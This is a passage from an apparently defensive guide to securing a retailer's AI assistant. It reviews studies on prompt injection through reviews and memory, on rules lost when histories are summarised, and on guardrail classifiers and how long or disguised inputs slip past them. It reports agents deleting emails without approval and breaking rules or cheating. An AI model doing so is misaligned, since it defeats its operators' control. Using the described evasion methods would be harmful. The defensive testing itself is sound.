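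The retailer can limit what gets saved to a short list of fields, such as colour and delivery preferences, and fill them only from the customer's own messages. The assistant would then lose some useful details that fit none of the fields. Each entry should include its source and an expiry date, and a new statement should replace any earlier one it contradicts. The same paper reports that when facts changed, memory systems that only added entries did worse than having no memory.

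To test memory, the retailer has to run sessions in order, each starting with whatever the previous one saved. *MemoryDojo* (2026) uses this design. Testers should read the stored entries after each session, because a false memory may have no visible effect until a customer asks about the subject it concerns.

### Retrieved documents and tool results

An outsider doesn't need access to memory if the application retrieves their text directly. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins could copy text from the business's own website without separating product descriptions from customer reviews. Seven plugins then placed this text in system messages. In a sample of 100 online shops, 13 chatbots repeated details from reviews when asked about them. The researchers planted no text, so this measures exposure rather than attacks. The true number of exposed chatbots is probably higher, since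 the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

Published success rates for these injections range from under 1% to almost 90%, because the tests differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the low figures, which come from a public competition where 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and met conditions for concealing it.

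The highest figure comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026). Instructions hidden in documents succeeded 89.7% of the time on the small Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5. Four kinds of attack succeeded at most 5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, so at least one other kind must have succeeded far more often than the 10.7% average.

An agent can complete the user's task and still follow an injected instruction. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs according to a model judge, or 15.4% according to fixed rules, and that no tested model refused in more than 1.0% of runs. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and often also carried out the planted instruction. A customer would see a normal answer, so testers need to inspect the tool calls.

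How an application labels a text can also affect whether an injection succeeds. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in group-chat messages succeeded on every model tested, while those in emails succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. The agent labelled group messages as coming from the user and tool outputs as tool results. The channels differ in other ways, but the paper attributes at least part of the weakness to how the agent handled chat messages.

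Red Hat, a software company, recommends labelling every retrieved passage with its source and a level of trust, such as "curated policy" or "untrusted external". The retailer could also keep reviews in a separate data store that the assistant searches only for questions about customers' opinions. A planted instruction may work despite the labels, in which case access controls on the refund tool limit the damage.

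Testers can place a harmless instruction in each source that an outsider can write to, including reviews, supplier sheets and emails, and see whether the assistant follows it. Red Hat advises keeping such tests and repeating them after any change to the prompts, model, retrieval or rules.

### Histories that the application shortens

A long conversation can lose a rule without any attacker when the application replaces older messages with a summary, which developers call compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summaries only tripled in length as the input grew from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens. A longer history therefore leaves less room in the summary for each instruction.

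In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that the OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted no emails without approval in any of the 100 sessions before the history was compacted into a summary, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

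Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern across seven models and nine tasks. No model broke a rule while the full history was present, but models broke rules in 30% of trials after the history was compacted. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for business rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as protecting personal data, which models often respect without being told. Refusal training therefore offers the least protection for rules that a retailer writes itself.

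Estimates of how often instructions survive vary widely:

| Study | Material | Instructions that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rules inserted into histories of mostly 100,000 tokens | 17% on average |
| Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) | 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions | 81% |

The lower average includes two methods that summarise without a language model and that kept almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also built some of their histories by joining more than a hundred separate chats, which made the rule harder to recognise as relevant. The higher average, from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, includes many descriptions of what to build, which summaries rarely lost. Summaries lost instructions about what not to do, which most resemble an operator's prohibitions, 36.8% of the time.

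Repeated summaries make the losses worse. In another test by Salle and colleagues, models had lost an average of 0.9 of their three rules against cheating after the first summary and 1.9 after the tenth, although the summarising prompt asked them to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. The models began cheating before the first summary, so losing the rules did not cause them to start.

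Cutting old messages instead of summarising them isn't necessarily safer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that rules are lost through rewriting rather than shortening. It bases this partly on a coding test in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising. But as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in that test left the original task prompt in place, so neither could lose the rules in it. When Chen kept only the most recent turns, violations reached 38%, more than with summaries. Keeping the oldest turn as well reduced them to zero.

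The best remedy is to keep rules out of the text that the application shortens. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the application preserved. For rules that arrive later, such as a customer's request not to cancel an order without asking, the application can keep a separate list and add it after each summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to build such a list, and it captured over 90% of the rules. In Chen's tests, restoring the rules word for word brought violations back to zero, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

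AWS recommends sending an alert when the context window is nearly full, then cutting inessential text. The application needs to exempt rules from that cut. The payment software should also enforce the refund ceiling.

There is little evidence on whether summaries preserve earlier refusals, because these studies measured only whether rules survived. It is reasonable to worry that a summary could drop a refusal by accident, since Crescendo deliberately removes refused exchanges before trying again. The application can avoid relying on the summary by recording each refused refund with the order and restoring that record too.

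To test its own application, the retailer can place a harmless rule, such as always quoting prices with tax, in the system prompt, an early customer message or a retrieved document. Testers then extend the conversation until the application has shortened it once, three times and five times. Each time, they check whether the rule is still in the text sent to the model and whether the assistant follows it. They also run the same requests with the full history to separate the effect of shortening from the effect of length.

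### Tracing one harmless instruction

A marked instruction can show how text travels between these parts of the system. In a test copy of the assistant, the retailer adds a sentence to the returns policy instructing the assistant to end answers about returns with "happy whisking" and a number. Each run uses a different number, so testers can search every log for it and tell the runs apart. They also run the test without the sentence to check whether the phrase appears anyway.

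The trace has five steps:

1. A test customer asks about returning a kettle, and testers check whether the marked passage reached the model.
2. They check whether the answer ended with the phrase.
3. They search the customer's stored memory for the number and read the new entries, since the memory system may have reworded the instruction.
4. They remove the passage from the document store and start a new session on the same account. If the number still reaches the model, only memory could have carried it.
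5. They ask about another return and check whether the answer ends with the phrase.

Testers then repeat the trace with the sentence in a customer review instead of the policy. Suppose they run each version 100 times and get these invented results:

| Step | Sentence in the returns policy | Sentence in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Passage reached the model | 96 | 60 |
| First answer followed it | 70 | 9 |
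| Memory saved it | 12 | 6 |
| Later session loaded it | 11 | 5 |
| Later answer followed it | 10 | 4 |

It is a fault for the assistant to follow an instruction in a review, or to save either version as a customer's preference. Following the policy isn't necessarily a fault, because the retailer's own staff control that document. The assistant followed the review in only 9 of the 60 sessions in which the review reached the model, but in 4 of the 5 later sessions that loaded it from memory. This is probably because the memory no longer showed where the instruction came from. Blocking memories that come from documents would remove the last three steps for both versions, and the retailer can rerun the trace to check that the block works.

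Testers can extend some of the first sessions until the application summarises them, then search the summaries for the number. They should also open a session on a second account. If the number appears in that session after the passage is gone, the application is sharing one customer's stored text with another.

The trace can show what the retailer would have to clean up after an attack. If removing a document leaves behind the memories it produced, staff need a way to find and delete every entry from that source. Testers can't use the trace to estimate how often a real attack would succeed, since a model may follow a harmless request more readily than one to pay out money.

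## Choosing guardrails: what each layer reads and how it decides

The retailer can now choose guardrails to stop the attacks that worked in its tests. Guardrails differ mainly in what they read and how they decide.

### The layers in the order a message meets them

| Layer | What it reads | How it decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and rate limits | The size of a message and the number of recent requests from the account | Compares a count with a fixed limit | Short, harmful requests |
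| Input classifier | The customer's message, plus any history or documents the application includes | Estimates how likely the text is to be an attack | What the model will answer |
| System prompt | Nothing, since it is itself text for the model | The model tends to follow it, as trained | Any attack that outweighs the instruction |
| Probe on internal activations | Numbers the model computes while processing text | Estimates from those numbers whether the exchange is harmful | Anything outside the context window |
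| Output classifier | The draft answer, sometimes with the conversation | Estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful | Payments a tool has already made |
| Redaction of personal data | The draft answer, or text on its way to the model or a log | Matches patterns, or estimates which words are personal | Whether the customer is entitled to the data |
| Permission check | The logged-in account, the requested record or payment, and the shop's own records | Applies a written rule | Whether the customer's story is true |

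The right wording can change the result of a classifier or probe, because these estimate what a text means, but persuasive wording has no effect on the limits and the permission check, which are rules.

A rule still depends on the data it uses. Suppose a customer paid $60 for a kettle. A check that no refund exceeds the purchase price would allow two refunds of $60, so it has to subtract earlier refunds from the price. It also has to take the customer's identity from the login session, because if the model fills in the account number, someone who can manipulate the model can choose whose orders the software looks up.

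Redaction can use rules or a trained model. A rule can find most card numbers because they have a fixed format, but finding names and addresses usually takes a trained model, which will miss some. Neither method identifies whose address it has found. If the software masks every address, the assistant can't confirm where an order is going. The retailer could instead compare each address in a draft answer with the logged-in customer's record and mask any that don't match. Masking data before it reaches the model also keeps it from the provider, but then the model can't use it.

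### Delay and cost

Rules add little delay, because comparing two numbers takes far less computation than running a language model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) timed several classifiers on a consumer graphics card. Guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, took 50 to 90 milliseconds. The study's probe took 26 milliseconds when a model had to run just to supply its input, but only 4 milliseconds when it used numbers that the assistant's model was computing anyway.

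If an output classifier reads only complete answers, the customer sees nothing until the model has finished. A streaming classifier avoids this wait by scoring the answer as the model generates it. It can stop the answer partway, but the customer can read whatever came before the stop.

Most of the cost of running classifiers comes from reading long prompts. In conversations Anthropic sampled from its own chat product for a 2025 cost estimate, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer was 607. If a pair of classifiers reads the input and the answer once each, 97% of the tokens they read are input. The retailer's 8,000-token prompts would have a similar effect, unless its input classifier reads only the customer's message and not the documents.

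### Scores and thresholds

A classifier usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and the application blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's million monthly exchanges are attacks. With invented figures, a classifier might perform like this:

| Threshold | Unsafe recall | False-block rate | Attacks missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
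|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 2% | 20 | 19,980 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.3% | 100 | 2,997 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.05% | 300 | 500 |

Because attacks are rare, more than three-quarters of the exchanges blocked at a threshold of 0.6 are harmless. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the retailer must use a better classifier or give the existing one more relevant information.

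Vendors often quote recall at a fixed false-block rate, but the figure depends on which harmless texts they used. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compared four classifiers at thresholds that blocked 1% of harmless prompts. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions. It caught only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. ShieldGemma gives such questions high scores, so its threshold must be much higher to let 99% of them through. WildGuard, another guard model, caught at least 97.5% in every combination. The retailer's customers ask what kills limescale and which knife cuts through bone, so it should set its threshold using their questions.

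### Fixed categories and written policies

Many downloadable guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, were trained on harm categories chosen by their developers. They are fairly small, and anyone can compare them on the same tests. But categories such as weapons and hate speech don't cover a promise to refund a three-year-old kettle, so the retailer can't use such a model to enforce its returns policy.

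A business could instead put the policy in the prompt of a general model and ask whether a text complies, so staff could change the guardrail by editing the policy. How well this works depends heavily on the model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) asked general models to rate the risk of 49 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered. Detection ranged from 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 96% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the study describes a trade-off between detection and cost.

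The models in that test received a one-line request for a score and no written policy, so the results don't show how well they would apply a retailer's rules. The 20 harmless prompts were also too few to estimate a false-block rate. A policy-reading guardrail is a language model, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Developers can also use a written policy to train a classifier. A language model generates examples of what the policy allows and forbids, and the developers train the classifier on them. Changing the policy requires new examples and more training. Anthropic calls the policy a constitution and the resulting model a Constitutional Classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a multilingual classifier of this type with published weights.

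The extra work of training seems to improve the results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares Anthropic's trained classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were only prompted to do the job. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. Part of the saving came from using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

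### Constitutional Classifiers, first version

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution lists both permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues generated examples for each subject, translated and reworded them, and added automatically generated attacks. One classifier read the prompt, and another read the answer as the model produced it, predicting at every token whether the complete answer would be harmful.

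This system has two versions, and their results are easy to confuse. Anthropic invited testers to attack the first, a prototype, for a bounty of up to $15,000. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports described an attack that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat product, which made it unusable for businesses.

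Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defences:

| Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

In this comparison, outside checks added far more protection than refusal training had. The prototype's tendency to block almost anything must explain some of the effect. But classifiers built with improved methods had lower attack success rates on these prompts while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, though no tester had attacked them directly.

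The second version covered only chemical weapons. Of about 10,000 generated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The researchers had removed attacks that failed even on an unrestricted model, so the 86% applies to a selected set of strong attacks. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues add that it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

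They tried many threshold combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one with the highest recall that stayed within set limits on false blocks, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on ordinary multi-turn conversations. The retailer can use the same method with its own limits.

Stopping an answer partway worked in most cases. In 1.17% of attack attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer only after the model had given harmful information. A software fault in the prototype also let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, so the retailer should test the guardrail as installed.

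In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by the classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a field of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described this jailbreak as the result of a bug bounty, although the earlier invited bounty had found no universal jailbreaks. The public test made attacks easier than usual because an automatic grader gave participants feedback on their progress and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

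### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could evade the first version by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the compute needed for classification by 50%, because a larger model now read the answers.

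To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier. When the first stage is wrong about a harmless exchange, the customer gets a second check instead of a refusal, so its threshold can be low. The cheaper classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

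1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so the next saving had to come from there. The researchers replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. In its basic form, the probe calculates

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* holds a learned weight for each, *b* is a learned constant and *σ* converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for one open model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is less likely to trigger it.

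The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, which reduces average computation from 0.43 units to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold reduction the paper reports. For those exchanges, the final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the separate classifier 45%. In tests on recorded attacks, a probe and a separate classifier did better together than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. Two separate classifiers were more alike, and combining them helped less.

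The paper compares four systems. A high-risk attack is one that answered more than five of the eight target questions in enough detail.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
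| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic puts the system's total compute overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but its rebuilt first version refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so false blocks made up at most 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, a business with a million exchanges a month would see up to 500 false blocks.

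The evidence of greater robustness is weaker, because testers found so few high-risk attacks. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the rebuilt first version, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The tests also used different questions, rewards and guarded models.

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. For this test, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The one high-risk attack in the table took its discoverer 30 hours.

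The definition is this demanding because making a weapon involves many steps, and someone without expertise can't tell which answers are wrong, so they need reliable help with nearly all of them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the same goal in the 2025 test, arguing that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is decisive for the retailer, since a single wrongful refund costs money even if the trick never works again.

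Whether a search finds a jailbreak also depends on who is searching. Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak of the system with two separate classifiers, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. The paper gives no comparable result for the final system.

Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own product, but it says that the US and UK institutes for AI safety and security also evaluated several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. More broadly, UKTN (2025) reported that the time the UK institute needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, but that every system it tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

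### Results since January 2026

The low refusal rate did not last when Anthropic extended its filters to hacking in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The filters send flagged questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer still gets an answer. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. That ceiling is 100 times the earlier refusal rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, but no longer did so by the time of publication.

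On 12 June, a US government directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the dispute appears to have been about whether users could bypass the guardrails. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but Willison (2026) notes that the company classed the attack behind the government's response as potentially "narrow, non-universal". Customers apparently lost access because of an attack that Anthropic's headline measure, universal jailbreaks, does not cover. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access had returned by 1 July.

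A more recent test compares different guardrails on the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, with the safeguards it sets for different customers.

| Safeguards | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 | 0 |
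| Approved security defenders | 46 | 4 |
| Approved testers who simulate attacks | 0 | 34 |

The access settings probably explain the difference, since nothing else changed. The article mentions no attempts to disguise the requests, so the result shows how much the guardrails cover, not how well they resist an adaptive attacker.

Anthropic has also added monitoring in which the model rates each conversation after responding, as described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may have missed some misuse itself. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* points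 out that the method doesn't block anything, so it can only help staff respond to harm and prevent a repeat.

A check on one exchange can't detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a service for finding such patterns entered public beta in November. The service keeps the conversations in the customer's own cloud storage.

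### What the retailer can use

Constitutional Classifiers show that checks outside the model can stop attacks that get past refusal training, but that evidence concerns weapons, not retail. A provider's weapons classifier is not designed to flag a request for an undeserved refund. To catch such requests, the retailer would have to write its own policy, generate examples and repeat the tests.

A business that uses a model through an API can't copy the probe, because the API returns text and not activations. A business that runs a model with published weights could train its own probe, but would need to test it under the conditions in which it will be used. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and tested them at different numerical precisions and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). These settings did not affect probes that read the prompt, but for probes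 that read generated text, accuracy changed in 74% of comparisons, by up to 2.35 percentage points.

For each of its four possible losses, the retailer can start with the check that depends least on judging language:

| Possible loss | First guardrail | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | An order lookup that returns only the logged-in customer's records | Personal data in reviews and other documents |
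| Unauthorised refund | A payment rule that checks the order, the policy and earlier refunds | Claims the records can't settle, such as whether the kettle failed or someone dropped it |
| Harmful answer | An output classifier that also reads the question and the product's safety sheet | Dangerous advice that the classifier fails to recognise |
| Off-topic answer | A small input classifier | Borderline questions, at little cost |

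Harmful answers justify the most expensive classifier, and the retailer can limit the cost by checking answers in two stages. A small guard model could screen every exchange with a low flagging threshold and pass perhaps 10% to a general model that has the safety sheet and the written policy. Any harmful answer the small model misses would reach the customer. That risk grows in long conversations, because guard models tend to miss more in long text.

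## Testing guardrails on long inputs and whole conversations

A guard model is a language model too, so it may have the same trouble with long text as the assistant it protects. If both fail on the same input, the guardrail adds little protection there, even if it does well on short prompts.

### Fifteen guards at eight lengths

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took short passages labelled safe or unsafe in public test sets and placed each one in neutral text from Wikipedia. The texts had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They had first discarded any Wikipedia text that a guard flagged, so the correct verdict on each of the 30,400 texts was the label of the passage inside it.

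The evaluation covered 13 models with published weights. Two of them have a strict and a loose setting, which are counted separately, so the results cover 15 guards. The table gives the unsafe recall of seven of these guards, and its last column gives the share of safe texts that each one passed at the greatest length.

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Safe texts passed at 32,768 words |
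|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.73% | 81.27% | 78.59% | 68.91% | 79.94% |
| PolyGuard | 91.86% | 86.95% | 74.41% | 50.32% | 77.81% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.86% | 79.95% | 62.82% | 33.45% | 95.25% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.41% | 17.09% | 21.68% | 25.09% | 85.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.14% | 25.86% | 15.68% | 14.50% | 98.25% |
| WildGuard | 86.36% | 13.73% | 2.27% | 0.09% | 56.94% |
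| ShieldGemma | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 88.0% |

Mean unsafe recall fell by 50 points, and more than half of that drop occurred by 4,096 words. The retailer's ordinary 8,000-token prompt is longer than that, at 4,800 to 6,400 words.

The gap between WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard grows from less than three points at 256 words to almost 69 points at 32,768 words. WildGuard also did very well in the short-prompt comparison used to explain thresholds, so a buyer who relied on short tests would have no reason to avoid it.

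Only the mean recall declined steadily with length, although the paper describes a steady decline for every guard. NemotronGuard V2's recall recovered from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768, and two other guards improved slightly at the greatest length. Testers therefore can't assume that a guard's recall at one length lies between its recall at a shorter and a longer length.

Recall on safe text changed by only 1.3 points on average. This is a fall in the paper's text but a rise in its table. The average hides two kinds of failure. At 16,384 words and above, ShieldGemma passed everything, harmful or not. In a test with only harmless documents, its false-block rate would have been zero.

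WildGuard often failed to produce a verdict. At 32,768 words, about 40% of its outputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted these as errors. In a real application, the effect would depend on how the surrounding software handles unreadable outputs. If it lets a text through whenever it can't find the word "unsafe", it will miss any attack that produces an unreadable output. If it blocks these texts instead, it will also block some customers' harmless long documents.

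### Dilution and length

Adding filler makes the text longer and makes the harmful passage a smaller part of it. Chen and colleagues call the second effect dilution. To separate the two effects, they made another set of texts that repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole length, so the text grew without diluting the harm.

| Text around the unsafe passage | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
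|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| Copies of the same passage | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

The averages with neutral filler differ slightly from the earlier ones because they cover the 13 models and count only the strict settings. Length alone still lowered performance somewhat, possibly because some texts exceeded a guard's input limit. But the fall with neutral filler was almost three times as large, so dilution seems to be the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because a text made of hundreds of identical passages is unlike anything a guard would receive in use.

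A separate study found dilution in a general-purpose model. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, added harmless ones and asked LLaMA-3 to pick out the harmful ones. The model found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences it picked were harmless.

Unsafe recall fell with every kind of filler tested, though by different amounts. In a smaller test of six guards, Chen and colleagues replaced the English Wikipedia text with real chat conversations, computer code or Chinese text. Unsafe recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% with chats, from 83.7% to 49.0% with code, and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese text.

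The harmful passage was slightly easier to detect, by about 2 to 4 points, when the filler was on the same subject. But Shah and colleagues found that related filler weakened Llama's refusals more than unrelated web code did. The filler that is hardest for the assistant may therefore not be the hardest for its guard, so testers need both kinds.

### From attention to score to verdict

A language model weighs the earlier tokens each time it computes a new one. These weights, called attention, add up to 1, so extra text can reduce the share that goes to a harmful passage. Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six guards and measured this share when the guard gave its verdict. It fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

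The guard then computes one score for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and the higher score decides the verdict. What matters is the margin:

margin = score(unsafe) − score(safe)

The margin shrank in all six guards as attention to the passage fell. The verdict flips when the margin drops below zero, so a small change in a guard's scores can cause it to start missing a passage.

The correlations remained after the researchers controlled for length, at 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall, so length does not fully explain why these three quantities fall together. Two experiments on texts of about 8,000 words or more provide better evidence of cause. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and left the same amount of filler, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts, so some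 of their correct verdicts were probably lucky.

In the second experiment, an eightfold increase in the attention that selected parts of each guard gave to the passage raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. The gain is much smaller than the loss from dilution, so the selected parts can explain only some of that loss.

This mechanism apparently came from the general models on which the guards were built. In each guard, the parts that attended most to the harmful passage were largely the same as in its general model, and guard training had mainly strengthened them. This supports the worry that a guard and an assistant can share a weakness, particularly if they come from the same family of models.

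### How far the finding reaches

All of these texts were synthetic, whereas a real customer's letter has a subject and an order, and may refer to the harmful part more than once. The guards also all had published weights, so the figures don't directly measure how commercial services perform. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) is one independent test that includes such services (Azure AI Content Safety, Google Model Armor, OpenAI Moderation and LakeraGuard), but it covers safety in the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, not long input. A business that buys one of these services should treat its performance on long text as unknown until it has run its own test.

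Training on longer examples may solve much of the problem. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) describe a guard from the software company ServiceNow that was trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 documents and conversations of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, some with harmful material inserted. It caught 96% of the unsafe texts and flagged 1% of the safe ones. It also caught 98% of attempts to manipulate a model, but raised false alarms on 11% of the texts that contained none.

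These results are far better than most in LongGuard, but the test may have been easier. ServiceNow wrote it, reported no results by length and did not run other guards on the same documents. When the guard reasoned before giving its verdict, its recall on unsafe texts fell from 96% to 78%, although more reasoning had made assistants safer in the long-prompt and multi-turn tests.

### Checking a text in parts

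If dilution is the problem, a guard should do better on short pieces of text. Chunked detection splits a text into parts, checks each one separately and blocks the whole text if the guard flags any part. It doesn't require retraining the guard and works even if the guard's weights are secret.

Chen and colleagues tried parts of 64 to 512 words. They chose the size for each guard based on the length of the text and whether it was a prompt or an answer. The guard first checked the whole text, and the software checked the parts only if the first result was "safe". The table shows the average results for six guards. F1 combines unsafe recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and is high only when both are high.

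| Measure | Whole text only | With chunked detection |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on LongGuard's own texts | 64.86% | 82.03% |
| Unsafe recall on many-shot jailbreaks | 73.59% | 100% |
| Unsafe recall on Shah and colleagues' attack | 65.00% | 81.25% |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged in LongGuard | 16.92% | 29.40% |

The gains varied widely between guards. Chunking hardly changed PolyGuard's average over five test sets, but raised NemotronGuard V3's by 40 points.

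The perfect score on many-shot jailbreaks is limited evidence of the guards' accuracy, because the test contained only attacks and a guard that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. More than half of the average gain came from one guard, YuFeng-XGuard, which originally caught 10.62% of the attacks. The attacks use invented dialogue to influence an assistant's output, and this dialogue had similarly disrupted the guard's output, leaving 88.1% of its responses unreadable.

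F1 also understates how much the method's rise in wrongly flagged texts would matter for the retailer. About 58% of LongGuard's texts were unsafe, whereas only one in 1,000 of the retailer's exchanges is assumed to be an attack.

### The price of many checks

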